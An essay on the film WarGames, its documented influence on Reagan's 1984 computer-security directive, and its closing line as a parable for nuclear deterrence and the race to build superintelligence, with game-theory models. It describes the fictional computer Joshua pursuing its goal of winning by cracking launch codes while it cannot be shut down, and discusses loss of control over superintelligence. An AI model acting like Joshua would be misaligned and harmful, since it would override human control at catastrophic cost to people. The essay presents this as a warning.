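# "The only winning move is not to play": the WarGames parable in debates on nuclear war and AI

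## The film WarGames and its last scene

*WarGames* is a 1983 American thriller about a teenager who breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. John Badham directed it from a screenplay by Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. It opened in the United States on 3 June 1983 and grossed about $125 million worldwide on a budget of $12 million. Many people who have never seen the film know its closing line. After simulating every nuclear war it can devise, the computer calls nuclear war "a strange game" in which "the only winning move is not to play." Writers on nuclear deterrence, arms races and the race to build advanced AI quote the line. Some also cite the computer as an early depiction of a machine that pursues a goal without understanding the stakes.

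### How the war starts

The film opens in an underground launch centre, where two Air Force officers receive an order to fire a nuclear missile. They cannot tell whether the order is a drill. Both men must turn their keys together, but the senior one takes his hand away. The younger points a gun at him and shouts at him to turn the key. The order was a drill, and many other officers also failed it by not turning their keys.

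John McKittrick, who runs the computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), decides that the men are the weak part of the system. He tells his superiors that the men failed because "they knew what it meant to turn the key." He succeeds in getting the men "out of the loop", and control of the missiles passes to a computer, the War Operation Plan Response (WOPR). Its designer, the AI researcher Stephen Falken, called it Joshua, after his dead son.

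*Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) quotes the speech that introduces the machine, Joshua. Joshua fights the Third World War as a game all day, every day. It estimates Soviet responses to American responses, counts the dead and looks for "ways to improve the score". AI researchers call the general technique self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself.

David Lightman, a bored high-school student in Seattle, knows nothing of this when he has his computer dial every telephone number in Sunnyvale, California, hoping to find a games company. One number connects him to a machine that lists games, including chess, poker and "Global Thermonuclear War". David works out that the password is "Joshua". The machine suggests chess, but he insists on thermonuclear war, takes the Soviet side and picks American cities as his targets.

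The game appears on NORAD's screens as a real Soviet attack. David breaks the connection, which interrupts the simulation, but Joshua continues without him. It telephones David, mistakes him for Falken and says that its goal is to win the game. It keeps feeding NORAD simulated bombers and submarines, and the officers raise the alert level step by step towards real retaliation. David, by now under arrest at NORAD, gets to a terminal and asks whether this is a game or reality, and Joshua replies, "What's the difference?"

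He escapes, and with his friend Jennifer Mack he finds Falken living under a false name on an island off Oregon. Falken asks the teenagers about tic-tac-toe, a game people stop playing once they learn that two competent players always tie. He says he never managed to teach Joshua that some games are futile and that there is a time to stop. In the war room, he says, "they believe you can win a nuclear war" and talk of "acceptable losses". Falken accepts the premise of the famous closing line, that nuclear war is pointless, well before the computer does, but he has given up and expects the war to happen anyway.

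His jibe at the war room had a real target in 1983. For decades American strategists had reasoned about mutual assured destruction, the condition in which either side, even if struck first, can still destroy the other. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, ideally by destroying the enemy's weapons before anyone can use them. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. While both sides can count on a second strike, neither gains by going first. Michael Grasso (2016), in *Falken's Maze*, traces the doctrine to the mathematician John von Neumann and the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the Air Force funded. Analysts there applied game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to the nuclear standoff. (In the film David digs up an old article by Falken and McKittrick called "Poker and Armageddon", on bluffing in just such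 a standoff.)

Some people did not accept that such a war was unwinnable. Herman Kahn, who had worked at RAND, argued in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* that the West could survive one. In 1980 President Carter's directive PD-59 set the aim of fighting so that an attacker would lose more than it gained. Much of the press took this as a plan for a "winnable" nuclear war, and Mandel reads Falken's line as a reference to the controversy that followed.

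### Tic-tac-toe with no players

Falken and the teenagers reach NORAD as Joshua is simulating a full Soviet first strike, with hundreds of missiles on the screens. The generals are ready to retaliate. Falken persuades them to wait until they know a warhead has landed, and the first bases that should have been hit report that they are unharmed.

After the alarm proves false, Joshua continues its game and starts trying combinations of characters to find the codes that will launch the real missiles. The officers who might have refused to turn a key are no longer at their posts. Nobody can log in to cancel the launch, and nobody can safely shut Joshua down, because the launch sites would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and fire their missiles.

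David calls up tic-tac-toe, and Falken tells him to set the number of players to zero so that the machine has to play both sides. The games go faster and faster, and each ends in a draw. Meanwhile, Joshua finds the launch codes and can now fire the missiles. Instead, it runs through its war scenarios one by one. Each opens differently, but the screen always shows "WINNER: NONE". Joshua then calls it "a strange game" and says "the only winning move is not to play". It gives up control of the missiles and proposes "a nice game of chess", the game it had first offered David.

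People who quote the line alone leave out parts of the scene. Nobody persuades Joshua to abandon the war. It reaches its conclusion by simulating the war to the end many times, which no government can do with a real one. It also stops when it could have launched, so it is choosing not to. The Soviet Union has not attacked anyone, and the film doesn't show how abstaining would have worked against an opponent who had already decided to fight. "WINNER: NONE" describes both a draw at tic-tac-toe, which harms no one, and a nuclear war, which would kill most of the players.

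### Where the story came from

Lasker and Parkes began in 1979 with a script called *The Genius*, about a dying scientist and the delinquent boy who is the only person able to understand him. Lasker had seen a television programme that featured Stephen Hawking, and the dying scientist later became Falken. The writers had not planned to write about nuclear war, and the early version had no computers or hacking. They added these after meeting Peter Schwartz, a futurist at the Stanford Research Institute, who told them about a new subculture of very bright children and made the connection between computers, games and the military.

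The writers still had a plausibility problem, because a military computer should not be reachable by telephone. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, so he called and asked. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, RAND put him in touch with Willis Ware, who had helped design software for NORAD. Ware had also warned in a 1967 paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network and roam through it. He told them that the NORAD computer was supposed to be closed, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a way in.

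In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, took the two writers for a drink after a tour of the base. Hartinger loved the film's message, which Lasker gives as "don't get humans out of the loop". He told them that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take humans out of the loop to save time, and that there had already been false alarms.

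According to Lasker, the film was a warning about handing the launch decision to a machine, though people now quote it as a lesson about the futility of nuclear war. Much of the plot fits Lasker's account better. For example, McKittrick's reform removes the only safeguard that worked in the opening scene, a man who refused to turn his launch key.

### Reagan and the 1984 directive

When Lasker was a boy, his parents often had Ronald and Nancy Reagan to dinner. Shortly before the film opened, he telephoned the First Lady's office and arranged a screening. White House staff recorded in *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) that the Reagans watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June. The following Wednesday, according to the same log, the president met congressional leaders about the American position in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

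Kaplan is the main source for what Reagan said at that meeting. Reagan put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he recounted the plot at length while some of the legislators suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey took the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service. A week later, Vessey returned and told Reagan, "the problem is much worse than you think."

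After fifteen months of memos and working groups, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984. The directive describes government and private systems as "highly susceptible" to interception and unauthorised access. It set up a steering group of cabinet members and made the director of the NSA the national manager for the security of such systems. Civil libertarians in Congress objected to giving a spy agency this domestic role, and Congress later removed much of that authority.

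There is good evidence that the film prompted this directive. Kaplan names the people who passed the question along, and Latham, who supplied the answer, went on to draft the policy. The dates also fit. The CIA's archive files what looks like an earlier version, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), under September 1983, three months after the screening. However, the story came to light late. Parkes learned of his film's part in it only when Kaplan interviewed him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*. Specialists also knew about the problem before the film. Ware had been describing it since 1967, and NSDD-145 replaced an earlier directive on protecting telecommunications. The film seems to have brought the president's attention to an old warning that other officials had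 ignored.

Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees also watched clips from WarGames while they considered the first federal laws against hacking. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American anti-hacking statute.

There is much less evidence that the film affected nuclear policy. David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers partly modelled David, claims in the same oral history that both superpowers took their weapons systems offline after the film and put more people in the loop, but he cites no document or decision. The released text of NSDD-145 does not mention nuclear weapons, although a few paragraphs remain secret.

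Mark Weinberg, a White House press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, is the best witness to its effect on the president. Writing in The Washington Times (2018), he called *WarGames* the only film he ever knew to have affected Reagan's thinking as president, but added that it reinforced views Reagan already held. Later, in the oral history, he said the idea that films influenced Reagan's policy on the Soviet Union or on nuclear weapons is "just not true". The two statements are compatible if "affected" means that the film stayed on Reagan's mind. The order of events also supports him, since Reagan already disliked mutual assured destruction and had called for a defence against Soviet missiles in March 1983, more than two months before he saw the film.

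Reagan's reaction to another film that year is clearer. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television drama in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". The entry is evidence about his mood, but it isn't evidence that the film influenced a decision.

The documented legacy of *WarGames* is in computer security, while its reputation as a parable rests almost entirely on the last scene. People have drawn three claims from that scene. The oldest is that nobody can win a nuclear war, so the only sensible course is never to fight one. Others extend the reasoning to races between rivals, and lately to the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all relevant domains. If such a race leaves every competitor worse off, they argue, the competitors should all refuse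 to race. The third claim is about the machine itself. Joshua's makers gave it the goal of winning, and it came within moments of killing millions of people in pursuit of that goal because nothing in its programming distinguished a war from a game.

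## When refusing to play is the best move, and what that says about nuclear war

Joshua plays tic-tac-toe, which always ends in a draw between good players. It then simulates nuclear war, finds no winner, and concludes that it should not play. The tic-tac-toe draws alone do not support that conclusion.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. If a win at tic-tac-toe is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, because one player's gain is the other's loss. *Elements of Game Theory* (Georgiou, 2015) defines a zero-sum game by this property. It also describes the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own, as a state of "no regrets", because each player would make the same choice again after seeing what the others did.

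### Why good players draw at tic-tac-toe

The standard way to solve a game like this is backward induction, which starts from the last moves and works back to the first. In the position below, it is X's turn, and the squares marked a, b and c are empty.

| X | O | a |
|---|---|---|
| b | O | c |
| O | X | X |

O threatens to complete a diagonal at a. If X takes b or c, O takes a and wins, so each of those moves is worth −1 to X. If X takes a, X blocks the diagonal and threatens to complete the right-hand column at c. O will then take c, because taking b would let X win at c. X fills b and the game is a draw, so a is worth 0 to X. Since 0 is better than −1, X takes a, and the position is worth 0.

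Once a player knows what the late positions are worth, the same comparison gives the value of the positions one move earlier, and so on back to the empty board. Tic-tac-toe has only 765 essentially different positions, so a computer can calculate all their values almost instantly. The empty board is worth 0, which means that either player can force a draw and neither can force a win.

A program that learns by self-play reaches the same answer by trial and error. It starts with a guess at the value of every position, plays both sides, and after each game shifts its guesses towards the result. At first it plays badly, which the film doesn't show (two players who move at random draw only about one game in eight). In the position above, it will sometimes play b as X, and eventually it will find that O can then win by playing a. Its guess for b then falls and it stops choosing b. As long as it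 keeps trying every move now and then, its guesses settle at the values that backward induction gives, and its games become draws.

None of this is a reason to stop playing. Abstaining is also worth 0, so it is no better than playing well. It is worse against a careless opponent, whom a good player can beat.

### From a draw to a mutual loss

The film's line also depends on the premise that playing leaves both sides worse off than not playing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* (2008), the traditional American view of the early 1980s was that a tie was the best anyone could hope for, "and even then, the US lost."

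The table below shows this when both sides have a secure second strike. Each box gives the American payoff first and the Soviet payoff second. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. A side that "holds fire" still retaliates if the other attacks.

| | Soviet Union holds fire | Soviet Union attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds fire** | 0, 0 | −100, −90 |
| **United States attacks** | −90, −100 | −95, −95 |

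Attacking first helps a little, because it destroys some of the weapons the other side would have used to retaliate. But both sides lose in every box except the top left. If the other side holds fire, attacking lowers the attacker's payoff from 0 to −90, so joint abstaining is a Nash equilibrium.

A side that is certain of being attacked does better by attacking too, at −95 instead of −100, so a war that both sides start is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this pattern a trust dilemma. On the payoffs above, holding fire is best only for a side that expects the other to hold fire too, which is why false alarms are so dangerous. The blogger NonZeroSumJames, in *BAYESIAN GAMES WITH NUKES*, gives Joshua's line as the conclusion of mutual assured destruction and goes too far in calling cooperation "the dominant strategy", which means the best choice whatever the other side does.

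### The argument for refusing, and the dollar auction

The argument behind the film's line has three premises:

1. Every way of playing ends worse than not playing.
2. Abstaining is possible.
3. A side that abstains is not exploited by one that plays.

Tic-tac-toe fails the first. The dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, is a harder test. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose bids go up in steps of five cents, and Ann has bid 90 cents and Ben 95. If Ann stops, she loses 90 cents. If she bids a dollar and Ben stops, she breaks even, so she bids. Ben can now lose 95 cents for certain, or bid $1.05 and perhaps lose only five cents. The same reasoning applies at any price, since another ten cents always seems small compared with the certain loss of everything bid so far.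 Shubik reported that the two bidders together often paid between three and five dollars.

Not bidding is good advice for anyone who expects a rival, and people who hear the rules tend to conclude that it is the only winning move. But a lone bidder can buy the dollar for five cents, which means bidding sometimes wins. So it is not a Nash equilibrium for everyone to abstain, since any one person could profit by bidding. Someone who abstains while others bid loses nothing, though another person may gain 95 cents.

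The auction is most useful as a test of whether abstaining is possible. A bidder loses nothing by staying out before the first bid, but anyone who quits after bidding loses more with every round. Governments in a crisis are usually like bidders who have already bid. They have made threats and moved forces, and they have to compare what they would lose by backing down with what they would lose by taking one more step.

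### Can anyone win a nuclear war?

Reagan said in a radio address on 17 April 1982, more than a year before *WarGames* opened, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1982). He and Mikhail Gorbachev repeated those words in the joint statement from their 1985 summit and promised not to seek military superiority (Reagan Library, 1985). In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain affirmed this in the same words in the *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022). It was the first time that all five had done so together, according to the *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022).

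Whether anyone can win depends partly on what counts as winning. Arms control analyst Michael Krepon traces the dispute in *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?*, published on Arms Control Wonk. He quotes a 1956 article in which Paul Nitze, an architect of American Cold War policy, defined "win" by comparing the two sides' positions after the war. By that definition, one side could win decisively.

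Under Nitze's definition, only the gap between the two sides' results matters, so the game becomes zero-sum. In the table, an attacker who ends at −90 against a victim at −100 is ahead by 10. Attacking therefore puts a side 10 ahead if the other holds fire and keeps it level if the other attacks, which makes it the best choice either way. Few leaders would be indifferent to losing most of their own population as long as the enemy lost more, so the definition is a poor guide to what a government should want.

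The strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne set a more demanding standard in *Victory is Possible* (1980). They wanted the United States to plan to defeat the Soviet Union "at a cost that would not prohibit U.S. recovery", in the words that Krepon quotes. Krepon takes this to mean fewer than 100 million American deaths. The article is better known for a figure of about 20 million, which Gray and Payne thought achievable with good defences and attacks on Soviet weapons. Gray had given the reason for such planning a year earlier in *Nuclear strategy*, where he argued that if deterrence failed, a president with no theory of victory would have to surrender or carry on without a clear strategy.

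This is a weaker challenge to Reagan's formula than the title suggests. A war that kills 20 million Americans is still far worse than no war, so playing is still worse than not playing. Gray does challenge the premise that a country can choose not to play. A country under attack no longer has that choice, and it may reasonably want something better than the worst outcome.

Reagan's administration held both views at once. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, signed guidance in 1982 for a "protracted" nuclear war in which American forces had to prevail. Weinberger said a defence secretary who planned not to prevail deserved impeachment. But he also wrote to the historian Theodore Draper that American policy rested on the belief that "there could be no winners in a nuclear war". These positions are consistent if the plan was meant to convince Moscow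 that it could not win either. Draper replied that dividing nuclear wars into more and less acceptable kinds was a step towards fighting one.

The critics had the stronger argument, which was that such a war would probably not stay limited. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw little chance of limiting it and thought that preparing for a protracted war could become a "bottomless pit". Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, wrote that more than 100 million people could die in each of the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe within half an hour. The Pentagon official Thomas K. Jones, by contrast, thought that the country could recover in two to four years if people dug shelters and had "enough shovels to go around". Fred Iklé, who supervised the drafting of Weinberger's guidance, admitted that "we have no empirical feedback on nuclear war", so nobody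 could settle the matter by experiment.

A more serious challenge comes from counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's weapons. If one side could destroy all of the other's weapons in a first strike, it might escape retaliation. In a 2006 essay that Krepon quotes, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States would probably soon be able to do this to Russia or China. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

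That is a huge change, but a disarming strike has to destroy every silo. If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and only about two would survive now, but the chance of destroying all 200 is still only 13%. Three warheads per silo raise it to 82%. If a perfect disarming strike is worth +10 to the attacker and a failed one is still worth −90, attacking beats holding fire only when the chance of complete success is above 90%. This calculation leaves out all submarines and mobile missiles.

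Krepon accepts that Lieber and Press were right about American superiority in 2006, but replies that Moscow and Beijing noticed and rebuilt their forces. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. Lieber and Press had allowed for such a response, and in 2017 they still thought the strongest nuclear powers could protect their arsenals. They worried more about weaker countries with small arsenals. So the claim that nobody can win a nuclear war depends on whether a country's weapons can survive an attack. It is well supported for the United States, Russia and probably China, but less so for countries such as North Korea.

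### Restraint that depends on a threat

The premise about exploitation is the biggest problem for the film's line. Suppose the Soviet Union in the table loses its second-strike capability, so that an American attack now gives the United States +10 instead of −90. Joint abstaining is then no longer an equilibrium, so the Soviet Union is in danger even if it continues to hold fire.

The economist Thomas Schelling built his account of deterrence on this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that a nuclear balance is stable when each side's ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, and that equal numbers of weapons do not guarantee stability. Oddly, this means each side should want the other's retaliatory weapons to be safe, since an enemy that fears losing them has a reason to fire early. It also means that missile defences can be dangerous if they work. *Fractional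 Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) applies the same logic to weapons that fly a low, partly orbital path beneath American defences. If they get through more reliably than ordinary missiles, they should make retaliation more certain and deterrence more stable.

If Schelling is right, refusing to fight a nuclear war is different from refusing to take part in nuclear deterrence, and avoiding war depends on continuing to take part in deterrence. The five governments that signed the 2022 statement took this view. Directly after affirming that nobody can win a nuclear war, they said that nuclear weapons should "deter aggression, and prevent war". Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on higher alert. It was still refraining from nuclear war, but it was actively using the threat of one. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that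 runs a podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the contest of nuclear threats depends less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves".

The argument then depends on whether the second strike is secure, and submarines are the main reason to think it is. Winter-Levy explained in the interview that seawater blocks radar, background noise masks a quiet boat, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. A single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

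New sensors have not made submarines much easier to find so far. Submarine reactors give off antineutrinos, particles that no hull can block. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (Hallsjö, 2026) estimates that, in a cautious worst case, one 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would have about an even chance of detecting a passing submarine. About 80 detectors across the much wider waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain would produce a weaker signal than that single one. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) similarly concludes that, even with AI, physics keeps the seas "far from transparent" for now.

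Govind Pimpale, a researcher on AI policy, thinks this could change by the mid-2030s. His paper *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) lists what a disarming strike requires. The attacker must stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that cost has been the obstacle, and that a country with a large lead in AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. Defence is hopeless if an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, but it starts to make sense at $100,000 per interceptor. Satellites could look for submarines by their wakes, and underwater drones could follow them.

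The weak point in Pimpale's case is that cheaper hardware does not provide certainty. He concedes that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily. Winter-Levy points out that the other side can also use decoys and jamming. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the strategist Edward Geist thinks that AI may help those who hide more than those who search. These replies depend on the defender having time to respond. Winter-Levy's co-author, Nikita Lalwani, accepts that a very fast takeoff in AI could "really change the calculus".

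Pimpale argues more convincingly that the fear of such a strike would do damage long before anyone could carry one out. A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has reason to build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely on launching before any warhead lands.

### Deterrence as the game to leave

Supporters of disarmament apply Joshua's line to deterrence itself. They see the contest of threats as the game, and they argue that governments are wrong to think they can play it forever without a war. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls nuclear deterrence an "uncertain and unsustainable practice".

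Simple arithmetic supports the case for abandoning nuclear deterrence. If deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once in a century is 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is still nearly 10%. Any constant risk makes war almost certain over a long enough period, so even a policy that works in most years eventually turns out worse than abandoning it would have. Nobody knows the true annual risk, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is consistent with either a very small risk or a moderate one and some luck.

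Deterrence theorists answer that leaving the game is not safe either. A country that disarms unilaterally is open to threats from any rival that keeps its weapons, so the premise about exploitation fails. Joint disarmament avoids that problem only if everyone complies. When each side has thousands of warheads, a rival that hides ten gains almost nothing, but in a world with none, those ten would give it a monopoly. Schelling argued late in life that a world without nuclear weapons would be full of countries ready to rebuild them at short notice, each with a reason to finish first and strike. Reducing arsenals is also dangerous because, as Lieber and Press note, every cut leaves an attacker with fewer targets to destroy.

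These are strong objections to disarming alone or quickly, but weaker ones to disarmament that is joint, gradual and closely inspected. And keeping nuclear weapons still carries a risk of nuclear war every year. In the 1982 address, Reagan credited the balance of nuclear forces with 37 years without a world war and called for more military spending to preserve that balance. But he also hoped for a relationship with the Soviet Union that would one day not depend on nuclear deterrents.

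## Whether the race to build superintelligence is a game to refuse

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, applied Joshua's line to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He was answering Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hoped that a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly and use it to gain military superiority. Tegmark expected China to race in response and both sides to cut corners on safety. He distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He considered the AGI race a suicide race because, he argued, people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

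In the comments on the essay, a reader quoted a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem. One of its characters foresees two rival strategic computers that keep growing, and his only remedy is "agreement at any price". Someone repeated Joshua's line in another comment, and someone objected in a third that the winning move is "agreement", which is quite different from not playing.

Tegmark wanted countries to keep developing "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control, and to hold back AGI until its developers could show that it was safe. He thought each country would adopt such safety standards out of self-interest, as countries do for medicines and aircraft, and that the United States and China could then coordinate. He therefore thought a country would benefit from holding back AGI even if it did so alone, while the reader who wanted agreement thought countries had to do so together.

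People still use the film to make its other point. In *Which games not to play*, Crick (2026) uses it to think about automation and "the limits of delegation", which is closer to what Lasker says he meant.

### A worked example

Two standard games illustrate the difference between these positions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though both sides would prefer joint cooperation. In a trust dilemma, such as the nuclear standoff between two sides with secure arsenals, a side does better by defecting only if the other defects, so joint cooperation is also an equilibrium.

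The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Two equally capable states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, so pausing together is worth 0.5 to each. A state that races alone is sure to finish first, and if both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Each racer independently carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe in which both states lose C.

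A state that races against a pausing rival has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 as long as C is below about 2.33. If both race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, so each has an expected payoff of about 0.36 − 0.28C. A state that pauses while its rival races has an expected payoff of −0.15C. Racing against a racing rival therefore has a higher expected payoff than pausing as long as C is below about 2.83.

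| One state's expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.75 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.60 |

When C is below 2.33, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.33 and 2.83 it is a trust dilemma, and the reader who asked for agreement is right. Above 2.83, pausing is best whatever the rival does, so Joshua's advice not to play holds even for a state acting alone. At every value of C, both sides do better if they both pause than if they both race.

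If each racer's risk is p, the thresholds are 1/(2p) − 1 and 1/(2p) − ½. They rise to 9 and 9.5 at a risk of 5% and fall to 0 and 0.5 at 50%. Someone as pessimistic about control as Tegmark should therefore favour abstaining unilaterally when facing almost any serious catastrophe.

They also depend on how bad it is to lose. C is the gap between a safe loss and a catastrophe, divided by the gap between winning and losing. A government that thinks defeat by its rival would be nearly as bad as extinction has a C close to zero, and on these numbers it should race. Another commenter on Tegmark's essay said the crux was whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

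### What the published models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of a race to build superintelligence in 2016. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the usual assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. It argues that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

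If superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, a rival that thinks it is losing the race has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finishes. An advantage that large probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. A government or company that could overpower every foreign army could also overpower its own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

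Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Their example differs from the worked example in what states want. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing by winning if its rival has stopped. If a joint pause is worth 1 instead of 0.5, racing against a pausing rival is always worse than pausing too, because racing yields at most 0.85. But a state that wants supremacy may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

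Even a state that wants only to survive may race if it distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. That government would build superintelligence if it considered being at China's mercy as bad as extinction.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for a leader and a laggard. Its model has four variables: the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C again), and uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build it. A side that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Different values of the variables produce four "worlds".

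| World | Stable outcome | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C is very high |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | C is high, but each fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, the laggard races | The gap is large and C is moderate |
| Preemption | Both race | C is low, especially when the two are close |

By their formulas, equal states competing for a winner-takes-all prize with little uncertainty face a trust dilemma when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. This range is much wider than in the worked example because only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so a second racer doesn't add to it. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so states unsure whether they can win have more reason to stop. If the leader would win 95% of contests on equal terms, it pauses whatever the value of C, but the laggard keeps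 racing until C reaches about 3.9.

The model favors pausing by assuming that a safe route to superintelligence exists. A state that pauses can still win, and if it wins, it does so safely. The model also reduces the race to two players who each choose once, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge.

They argue that governments increasingly see C as high, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark co-founded and that employs two of the paper's authors. Support seems weaker when a question mentions the rival. *What if winning the AI race means game over?* (Dobie, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two-thirds agreed that AI could destroy humanity. Asked whether to slow down for better safeguards if that meant falling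 behind China, 43% said yes and 37% said no.

### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 people recruited online played a simple version of the race. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

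Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, which could wipe out everything a winner had earned. Someone who always chose unsafe development faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

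The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one, at least when the two were level and the player had previously chosen safety. The finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Both results came from analyses the researchers had not planned.

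The design also gave people good reasons to take small risks. In a nine-round race at the 90% setting, a player who made one unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose safely would win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback. The experiment is some evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but because setbacks affected only the player who took the risk, it can't show how people would respond to a catastrophe that both sides share.

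### The case for racing

The usual objection to a pause is that the rival will not stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. It cited an announcement by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, of a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is good evidence that a Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would refuse a joint pause.

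According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races* (2025), advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did. If so, the United States is choosing between the last two rows of the payoff table, and racing is right as long as C is below 2.83. If China is racing mainly because the United States is, the American choice also affects China's, and the case for offering a joint pause is much stronger.

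The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from January 2026, argues that whoever builds AGI first would gain a decisive advantage. The winner could disable its rival's ability to retaliate, so the balance that restrained nuclear powers would disappear. Each side would then launch an unsafe system for fear that the other would launch first, a situation the essay calls a "suicide region". Like Tegmark, it argues that the race may be ruinous, but it predicts that rational governments will race anyway.

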